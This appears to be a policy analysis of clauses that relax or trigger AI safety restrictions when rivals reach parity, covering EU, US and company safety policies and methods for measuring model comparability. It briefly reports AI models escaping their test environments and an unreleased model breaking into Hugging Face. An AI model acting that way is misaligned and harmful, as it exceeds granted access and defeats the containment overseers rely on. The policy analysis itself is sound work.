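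The developer of an exempt model still has most of its other obligations. It must assess systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable, build safeguards against misuse, report to the AI Office and notify it of serious incidents. The AI Act itself also requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The Code is only one way of complying with the Act, so a company that relied on Commitment 6 to drop its protections altogether would be taking a legal risk.

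No signatory appears to have publicly said that it relies on the exemption. One might do so without outsiders knowing, since signatories' full reports go to the AI Office and outsiders generally see summaries at most. But large developers have little reason to use the exemption, because they must protect their leading models anyway, usually with the same staff and data centres, and would not want competitors to have even their older weights. The clause would be most useful to a smaller developer whose only model is some way behind the most capable open models.

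### The talks about a ceiling at the level of Chinese open models

In July 2026 The Washington Post reported that the US government was discussing whether to make open releases easier up to the level of the leading Chinese open models. No order setting such a ceiling followed. The idea still matters because it would apply a parity trigger to publishing weights, which nobody can reverse.

The release that month of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, explains the timing. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, the release shook investors' confidence in the American lead, and some officials in Washington had considered restricting open-weight models. Technology companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, objected. A ceiling at the Chinese level would have been a natural compromise, because American developers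 could publish models as good as those already available from China and the government could still object to anything better.

The ceiling has some merit as a test of marginal risk. An American model that only matched the Chinese ones would add little risk unless it were cheaper or more convenient to use. If the ceiling allowed no margin above the Chinese models, American releases would also not raise the baseline, so dangerous capability in open models would grow only as fast as Chinese developers increased it.

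That last feature is also the main objection. Chinese companies would set the limit on what American companies could publish, and the US government has no say over what Chinese companies release. Comparing against only one country's models is hard to defend on safety grounds, since an attacker can download a French model as easily as a Chinese one. Note 2 of the Diffusion Rule counted published models from anywhere. Counting only Chinese models makes sense if the aim is to stop customers who want open weights from turning to Chinese suppliers. That aim is commercial and strategic, and it might call for a different limit than preventing harm would. Developers would probably also time their releases around the limit, which is a problem with any limit tied to a rival's models.

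A ceiling also posed a legal difficulty, because it works by exempting models below it from a restriction. In July, the main federal policy on advanced models did not restrict publication. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, issued in June, cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or advance approval for publishing a model. Officials would first have had to find or create a restriction from which to exempt models.

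### When parity starts a restriction

Parity can also bring a model under a restriction. In August 2026, an official told WIRED that the government's new testing framework did not cover open models but would once they matched the most capable closed models.

The framework comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued in 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, consults other officials and then decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask for that decision,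 give the government its period of early access, and work with it to choose the first outside users. The order does not mention open-weight models.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect, but points out that smaller companies and academic researchers will have no way to know what the threshold is or how consistently the NSA applies it. This lack of information matters more when the benchmark also has to establish parity, because an open developer could not tell how close its model was to the frontier, and nobody outside the government could check a finding that it had arrived. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which may help a company that takes part.

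Officials presented the finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework's definition of a covered frontier model includes only closed models, and among those only state-of-the-art ones that could endanger national security. The framework does not make clear what either condition means. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Under that definition, an open model would remain outside the framework regardless of its score on the NSA's benchmark.

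One reason for leaving open models out is that the framework depends on developers' goodwill, and Chinese companies have no need to please the US government. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Alibaba's family of open models. But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) observes that the exclusion seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including them, partly because researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, as some closed models had. This is a fair reason to test open models, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer,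 would agree to a test.

The exclusion of open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the August meeting were already considering whether to extend the framework to them. The official who spoke to WIRED also gave a condition for doing so.

That condition has a serious flaw if "the closed frontier" means the best closed model at the time. Suppose a score of 60 on the secret benchmark marks the ability to break into a typical hospital's network. A closed model reaches 60 in April, and the government tests it before its release. An open model reaches 60 in December, by which time the best closed model scores 80. Because the open model is well short of the frontier, it goes untested, even though anyone can now download a model with the ability that justified testing in April. As long as open models lag by a few months, the condition might never be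 met, no matter how dangerous they become.

A fixed threshold would avoid this, and the order seems to require one, since it calls for setting the level at which a model should count as covered. A closed or open model could reach that level at any time. The reported definition adds "state-of-the-art", which ties coverage to the leading developers' latest models. A baseline that moves with the market is a poor choice for deciding which models to test, because the government needs to know how much damage a model could do.

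Timing is harder for open models too. Thirty days of government access can prevent harm only before the weights are published, because nobody can recall them afterwards. An open model would therefore have to be identified as comparable while it was still private, and its developer would have to submit it voluntarily. An American company might do so for its reputation, but the first open model to match the best closed models might well come from a developer that doesn't take part in the framework.

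The reverse rule could also conflict with the ceiling that officials discussed in July. If a Chinese open model matched the best closed models, the ceiling would make it easier for American developers to publish equally capable models, but the condition reported by WIRED would require those models to be tested first. The government could follow both rules by testing a model and then letting its developer publish it. But if the American model did badly in testing, officials would face the familiar question of what holding it back would achieve when the Chinese model was already available.

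All of this rests on accounts from people who attended or heard about private meetings. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. According to Fortune, some developers that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right was calling for publication, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The White House had still not released the text by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as an open question. The official's condition for open models is therefore known only from a statement to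 a journalist.

### The four compared

| Rule or proposal | Comparator | Measure | Judge | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, Note 2 (US, January 2025; never enforced) | The most advanced published model, from any country | Operations needed to match its benchmark results | The exporter, using official guidance or opinions, or the Bureau on request | Closed weights trained with fewer operations need no licence under 4E091 |
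| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 6 (July 2025) | Any downloadable model | "Capabilities", undefined | None named; presumably the signatory, subject to the AI Office | The Code's security duties lapse for an inferior model |
| Ceiling discussed in Washington (July 2026) | Leading Chinese open models | No public definition | No public definition | Open releases up to that level become easier |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409, as an official described its future (August 2026) | The closed frontier | Presumably the classified cyber benchmark | Presumably the Director of the NSA | Open models come under voluntary testing |

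Neither of the two written triggers, Note 2 and Commitment 6, includes a delay between the comparator's arrival and the end of the restriction. This is less risky than it would be in a clause that accepted exact parity, because keeping a model restricted for another 60 days gives defenders very little if a better one is already free to download. The stronger case for a delay is that the first reports about a new model are often wrong. Developers publish their own benchmark results on the day of release, and independent testers need time to find out whether the model is as good as its scores suggest. Under Commitment 6 as written, a signatory could drop its protections based on a rival's announcement.

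## Clauses in AI developers' own safety policies

OpenAI and Anthropic both include conditions about competitors in their safety policies. Most of these conditions concern how well the company must protect a dangerous model, or how long it must wait before building or deploying one. Neither company promises in its policy to open a restricted model to the public once a rival has an equivalent.

### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

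OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical could cause severe harm in a new way, so it needs safeguards even during development.

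Section 4.3, "Marginal risk", applies when another developer builds or releases a system that reaches High or Critical without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that capability, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
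- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

A hypothetical example shows why the limit on overall risk matters even when OpenAI stays more protective than its rival. Suppose 100 attackers try OpenAI's model, whose filters stop 99 of them, and those 99 then try a rival model whose filters stop 60 per cent. One attacker succeeds with OpenAI's model and about 40 with the rival's, for a total of about 41. Then OpenAI loosens its filters until they stop only 61 of the 100, still a slightly higher share than the rival's filters stop. Now 39 attackers succeed with OpenAI's model and about 24 of the other 61 succeed with the rival's, for a total of about 63.

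That calculation assumes that attackers stopped by one company's filters are as likely as anyone else to get past the other's. If the same 40 attackers could always get past the rival's filters, and the 39 who got past OpenAI's looser filters were all among them, the total would be 40 both before and after the change. OpenAI would therefore need to know how many of the same people can get past both sets of safeguards, and finding out would take the rival's cooperation or a lot of testing.

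The rival's model only has to reach the same threshold as OpenAI's, so the two can differ greatly in ability. In cybersecurity, the High range starts with models that can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" and ends just below Critical, the level at which a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. If a rival's model had only just reached High, OpenAI could consider weaker safeguards for a model near the top of that range. The clause does not limit the gap between the two models, so OpenAI would have to rule this out under the overall-risk condition.

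Staying "more protective" is also a weak requirement if the other developer has published its model's weights. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so almost any filter on a closed service would be more protective. In that case, nearly all of the protection comes from the overall-risk condition.

The clause has one advantage over Commitment 6 of the EU Code. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so it would presumably have to tighten them again if the rival improved its own. OpenAI can do this for a model it runs itself, but not for weights it has already published.

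In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework itself also covers systems that a developer has built and kept to itself. The announcement's narrower version makes more sense for misuse, because criminals can't switch to a model that only the rival company can use. The wider version is easier to defend for self-improvement, where much of the danger comes from what a developer does with a model internally.

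Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This could happen because the clause covers Critical models, but OpenAI would be adjusting the safeguards it requires, and the release would still have to meet all four conditions. Under the framework, OpenAI must also halt development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it is unclear whether an adjustment under section 4.3 could lift that halt.

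### Rivals in ordinary safeguard reviews

OpenAI can also take its competitors into account without using section 4.3. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Under section 4.2, the factors it considers include "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate this risk, the group reviews other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, and a committee of its board oversees the process.

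None of the four conditions applies to this review. The group could decide that a set of filters is sufficient partly because a rival's model is already available with worse ones, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had adjusted anything. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, with redactions where it considers them necessary, so outsiders might still learn that a rival had influenced the decision. The group could also ask for stronger safeguards if it noticed that several releases together had made the world more dangerous.

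Section 4.2 therefore seems more important in practice than the clause that drew press coverage. A company that can get the same result through an ordinary review has little reason to use a procedure that requires a public admission.

### Frozen and moving baselines in the same policy

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, to decide whether a model has reached its High threshold for biology. A model reaches the threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to those tools. OpenAI also gives 2021 as an example of a suitable date when deciding which kinds of risk to track. A risk counts as "net new" only if the same outcome wasn't already possible with existing tools and without advanced AI.

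OpenAI compares a model's capabilities with the tools available in 2021, so it can't cite other developers' similar models to argue that its own has stopped being dangerous. For example, suppose a rival publishes an open-weight model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and OpenAI then builds a closed model that can do the same. OpenAI's model still counts as High and needs safeguards because it adds a great deal to the tools of 2021, even though it adds little to what the novice can already download.

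OpenAI applies the moving baseline when it decides how strong those safeguards must be. Separating the High label from the strength of its safeguards is sensible but fragile, because the label protects people only through those safeguards. If OpenAI used section 4.3 to reduce them to slightly more than an open model's, the model would still be labelled High but would have very few protections.

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability has no baseline date. A model reaches it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the word "existing" is ambiguous. If a rival's model has already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI could argue that its own next model doesn't remove an existing one. The better reading is that a model counts if it could remove the bottleneck by itself, but a baseline date would have resolved the ambiguity. The High threshold for self-improvement has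 such a date, since OpenAI measures it against its researchers' productivity in 2024.

Anthropic's policies also contain both kinds of baseline. Version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) compares the help a model gives would-be weapon makers with what they could achieve using "2023-level online resources", and says this comparison is hard to make in practice. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel weapons.

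| Policy | Measured against a fixed date | Measured against what others have now |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Help with biological and chemical weapons (tools of 2021); AI research (its researchers in 2024) | The safeguards that a High or Critical model needs |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (online resources of 2023) | Whether people who get past the safeguards gain much over "other available tools" |
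| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with novel chemical and biological weapons (AI models of 2023) | Whether to delay a highly capable model; whether its risks are justified |

### OpenAI's promised rewrite

OpenAI may change or remove the clause. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, having concluded that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, and another, Astra, was close to or past the Critical cyber threshold.

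OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach Critical. It still referred readers to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by 18 November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's new safety reviews.

OpenAI also does not appear to have announced an adjustment under section 4.3. Because the clause requires a public acknowledgement, the lack of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used the clause, though it is not evidence about the reviews under section 4.2. The changes OpenAI publicised in 2026 tightened its safeguards. Constantin reported that OpenAI had made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20 per cent more computing. By November, OpenAI was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1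 Astra, to meet its own safety standards.

It would also have been hard to show that the clause applied to Astra. Anthropic, for example, had limited its strongest cyber models to vetted users, so OpenAI could not easily have cited them as models without comparable safeguards. An open-weight model at the Critical level would have been a much better example.

### Anthropic's footnote of 2025

In version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, a footnote to the paragraph on policy changes covers the case where another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

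Anthropic's footnote puts the argument from lost effect in a single sentence, and it is close to the escape clause Karnofsky suggested in 2024. Anthropic could act before the rival had passed the threshold, as long as the rival was "on track to imminently pass" it. Anthropic also argues in the footnote that its share of the risk "would be small", whereas OpenAI has to assess the effect on overall risk before it adjusts anything.

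Anthropic did not have to stay more protective than its rival, but it had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause has no such duty. Lobbying at least targets the real problem, which is that no developer can control what the others do, but it would not protect anyone in the months or years before a law passed.

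### Anthropic's commitments since February 2026

Version 3.0, a rewrite of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. For non-novel chemical and biological weapons, it plans to keep protections, including filters and security against theft, at least as strong as the current ones. This is firmer than the 2025 footnote because a rival's carelessness is no longer a stated reason for lowering those protections.

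The competitor clauses are now in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which covers three scenarios:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **All the relevant competitors are safe.** There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
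- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

When Anthropic is ahead, it commits to a delay that lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The delay can end because a competitor has caught up, even if Anthropic still can't show that its model is safe.

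A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress that probably comes from automated research. As a guide, Anthropic looks for a doubling of the usual pace. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to scaling up a model 9 times, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to scaling it up 81 times (9 × 9), because it would contain two normal years' progress. Being extremely good at breaking into computers would not make a model "highly capable", which is one reason Appendix A does not affect access to Mythos 5.2.

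Anthropic's policy doesn't define a "significant lead" in months, test scores or anything else. In June 2026, Anthropic expected competitors to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Given a similar forecast for a highly capable model, one executive could reasonably call 6 months a significant lead. Another could say that competitors would "soon" have such a model, which would mean the duty to delay never began.

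The standards of evidence also favour ending the delay. Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, but the delay ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it starts a delay in January, and in April a competitor claims to have automated its own research. If Anthropic can't verify the claim but is no longer confident of being ahead, the delay could end before anyone outside the competitor has seen the model.

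Another commitment might take over, depending on the competitors. If one of three competitors can't make a strong argument for safety, the commitment to match safe competitors doesn't apply either. Anthropic would still have its own plans and reporting duties, but the appendix wouldn't require it to delay. It does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

### Anthropic's reasons, and an objection

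Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer stopped while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

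This is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to pause. A company that is certain to be overtaken may achieve only a short delay by stopping, and lose its influence for good. But the argument depends on the company being more careful than the competitors it would leave in front, and every developer is likely to think that about itself. A company that paused for three months might also lose its lead but keep enough customers, researchers and computing power to remain influential when it resumed.

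A more basic problem is that the parity argument works best for misuse, while Appendix A concerns models that could automate AI research. A criminal who can use one model has less need of another, but one developer losing control of its model doesn't prevent another developer's model from causing a disaster. If two models each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 19 per cent. The second developer would have added 9 percentage points, almost as much as if its model were the only one.

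Anthropic could answer that the extra risk is worth taking if its own model helps researchers make every other model safer. That might be true, but a competitor's arrival can't establish that benefit, so the claim would need its own evidence.

Under its safety policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must use the report to compare its models and protections with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official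 responsible for the policy make the decision.

These procedures are more demanding than OpenAI's, but they lack a rule like OpenAI's about staying more protective than the competitor. A policy that combined the two would be considerably stronger than either, because an insufficiently protected model would be subject to both a fixed minimum and a decision by people outside management.

### Lower safeguards and wider access

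Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2025 footnote allow the companies to lower their safeguards. This seems different from letting more people use a model. A developer could relax a model's filters while still offering it only to vetted hospitals, or open the model to everyone without changing the filters.

In OpenAI's framework, limiting who can use a model is itself a safeguard. One argument OpenAI can make for a deployment is "Trust-based Access", the claim that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm. If section 4.3 allowed OpenAI to require less protection against cyber misuse, the clause would leave OpenAI to choose how to meet the lower standard. OpenAI could presumably drop the vetting and keep the filters, or keep the vetting and drop the filters. The second option would probably be safer if the vetting were effective.

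When a delay under Appendix A of Anthropic's policy ends, the company may resume development or deploy the model, but the appendix does not determine who gets access or which filters apply. Anthropic could end the delay and still offer the model only to vetted users.

None of these clauses gives excluded users any rights. OpenAI "could" adjust its safeguards, and Anthropic "might" have lowered its own. If a comparable model appeared, a small security firm could not use either policy to demand access. The clauses protect the developer from bearing a burden that its competitors avoid, which is a different purpose from that of the fairness argument for ending vetted access.

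### What binds the companies

Anthropic describes its policy as a "voluntary framework". The chief executive and the responsible official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a rival or government planning around the wording of Appendix A could not count on it lasting. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a decision to end a pause without judging whether the lead had gone.

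OpenAI can likewise rewrite its Preparedness Framework, and is doing so. On 28 May 2026, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law on advanced AI and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document applies the relevant parts of it.

Those parts include the 2021 baseline but not the marginal-risk clause. A model reaches the second of three risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. The first tier covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", and sets no date for the comparison. If downloadable models count as publicly available information, a new model could fit the first tier because it adds little to those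 models, and the second because it adds a lot to the tools of 2021. OpenAI should presumably apply the higher tier in that case.

The legal document also covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI might therefore satisfy section 4.3 and still be barred from deploying a model. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, it may not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. The document makes no exception for when a competitor is less careful. But OpenAI itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, based on sources including market analyses and what it has learned from other deployed models.

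## How to measure whether another model is comparable

Most of these clauses do not specify how to establish that a rival's model is comparable. A tester could compare the computing that went into the two models, their scores on a general index, their results in the restricted domain, or how much they help real people. The choice matters because different tests can give very different results. In spring 2026, estimates of how far the same open-weight model trailed the best closed ones ranged from two to eight months, depending on the test.

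### Training compute

Note 2 of the AI Diffusion Rule measured parity between models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know this figure before anyone tests the model and can't lower it by making the model underperform, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI's closed model Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released the following January. By these estimates, Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computing, yet the two models have almost the same score on Epoch's general index (147.4 and 148.2, respectively). A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which falls below it by a factor of 17.

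Epoch labels the Grok 4 figure "speculative", but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have needed over eight times as much computing. Epoch lists no estimate for many leading closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses while it works on a task, which can change its results considerably. Training compute is more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding whether two models are equal.

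### General capability indices

An index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) builds its index with a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that:

> probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

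CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI scored it at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. So if DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

This method can compare models that took partly different tests, and one odd result has little effect on the estimate. Its weakness is that it reduces each model to a single estimate of ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in competition mathematics (97 per cent against 92) and did about as well in science, but CAISI estimated that it would solve 32 per cent of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, against 46 per cent for Opus 4.6. In an index that weights each domain equally, a high mathematics score can offset a low hacking score.

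Relying on an overall capability index can also keep a restriction in place too long. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from the previous December. In cybersecurity, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6, from February. If a clause had restricted Opus 4.6 because of its cyber abilities but used the overall index to decide when to end the restriction, the restriction would have continued after GLM-5.2 matched those abilities.

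Easy tests can make unequal models look comparable. On problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent and Mythos Preview 95 per cent, because both had nearly reached the maximum. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80 per cent. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, and that using a single set for all models is a mistake. If a clause named its benchmarks in 2026 and never replaced them, models would probably appear comparable within a year or two, whether or not the real gap had narrowed.

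A tester has to score both models on the same version of an index, because replacing the benchmarks in it can change the scores. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. In November the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored only 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The score was lower because Artificial Analysis had changed its method, not because Chinese models had become worse.

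Epoch's index also includes only models with enough public results. Developers sometimes keep their most capable models private, for safety or commercial reasons, so the index may lack a score for the restricted model.

### Tests in the restricted domain

If a restriction exists because of one dangerous ability, the obvious way to compare models is to test them for that ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes two ways the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this for hacking. AISI gives each model 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program, with five attempts at each. It also has models attack simulated networks. The best-known network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

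AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier at every difficulty level of the 70 narrow tasks. But only 8 of those tasks are at expert level, the level that matters most for a restricted model, so a single task changes the score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

"Cyber" is also too broad a domain for a clause. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 per cent of the hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6 per cent. On ExploitBench, where models must turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent. If a clause ended the restriction on Mythos Preview once another model reached 90 per cent of its score, GPT-5.5 would have met that threshold on the puzzles but not on ExploitBench, where it reached 71 per cent of Mythos Preview's score.

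A benchmark score that includes partial credit can hide whether a model can complete an attack. ExploitBench awards points for steps towards an attack, such as making the program crash. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, well above GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never reached the final step, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models reached it in 20 tasks on average. If a clause is meant to keep working attacks away from criminals, it should compare models by how many working attacks they produce.

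Simulations are easier than real networks in some respects. "The Last Ones" has no human defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a deliberately placed attack path. Tests on real software come closer to the actual harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes an October 2026 report on the Firefox web browser. The open-weight GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, to build working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. This shows that an open model can do serious damage even if it lags the frontier, but it doesn't establish parity with any closed model.

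### Studies of how much a model helps people

OpenAI and Anthropic define their biological thresholds by how much a model helps a person, which a test of the model alone can't measure. To measure it, researchers need a trial that randomly assigns volunteers to use the restricted model, the comparison model, or only the tools people already have, and counts how many in each group complete a task.

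A study comparing two models also needs a group that uses neither. Finding no difference between the models is informative only if at least one of them helped participants do better than this group. If almost nobody or almost everybody succeeds in every group, the models look equal only because the task was too hard or too easy.

Trials that compare how often volunteers succeed with each model come closest to measuring marginal risk, but they are slow and need many people. If 10 of 50 volunteers succeed with each model, the true difference in success rates could still plausibly be as large as 16 percentage points in either direction. A practical laboratory task can take weeks, and both models may have successors before the results are ready. Volunteers also have to work on safer substitutes for tasks such as making a pathogen or attacking a hospital, and we may learn little about professional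 criminals from trials with novices.

Cheaper tests of a model's answers cannot replace trials that measure how much the model helps people. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model could therefore look unsafe on such a test while giving useless advice. Trials are probably most realistic as an occasional check on whether models that score higher on a domain test also help people more.

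### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch's index gives the longest series of measurements, and government testers have added their own since 2025. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applied Epoch's method to cyber benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days that open models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

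| Source and date | Open-weight model | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General index | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General index | About 6 months |
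| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Earlier scores of closed models | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Earlier scores of closed models | 177 days |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. It warned that these results do not support inferences about other capabilities. More importantly for a restriction on a model like Mythos Preview, it also warned that they do not predict whether later open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

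DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag behind closed models depends on the test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it matched closed models that were about two months old. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, it was five months behind. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't the leading model even then, so AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months slightly understates the lag. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, using several tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

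The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four. Epoch's rule is reasonable for describing a trend, but a clause that used it would end restrictions while the comparator was probably still worse. The rule would also favour models with few test results, because their scores are less certain and so are more likely to be higher in 5 per cent of recalculations.

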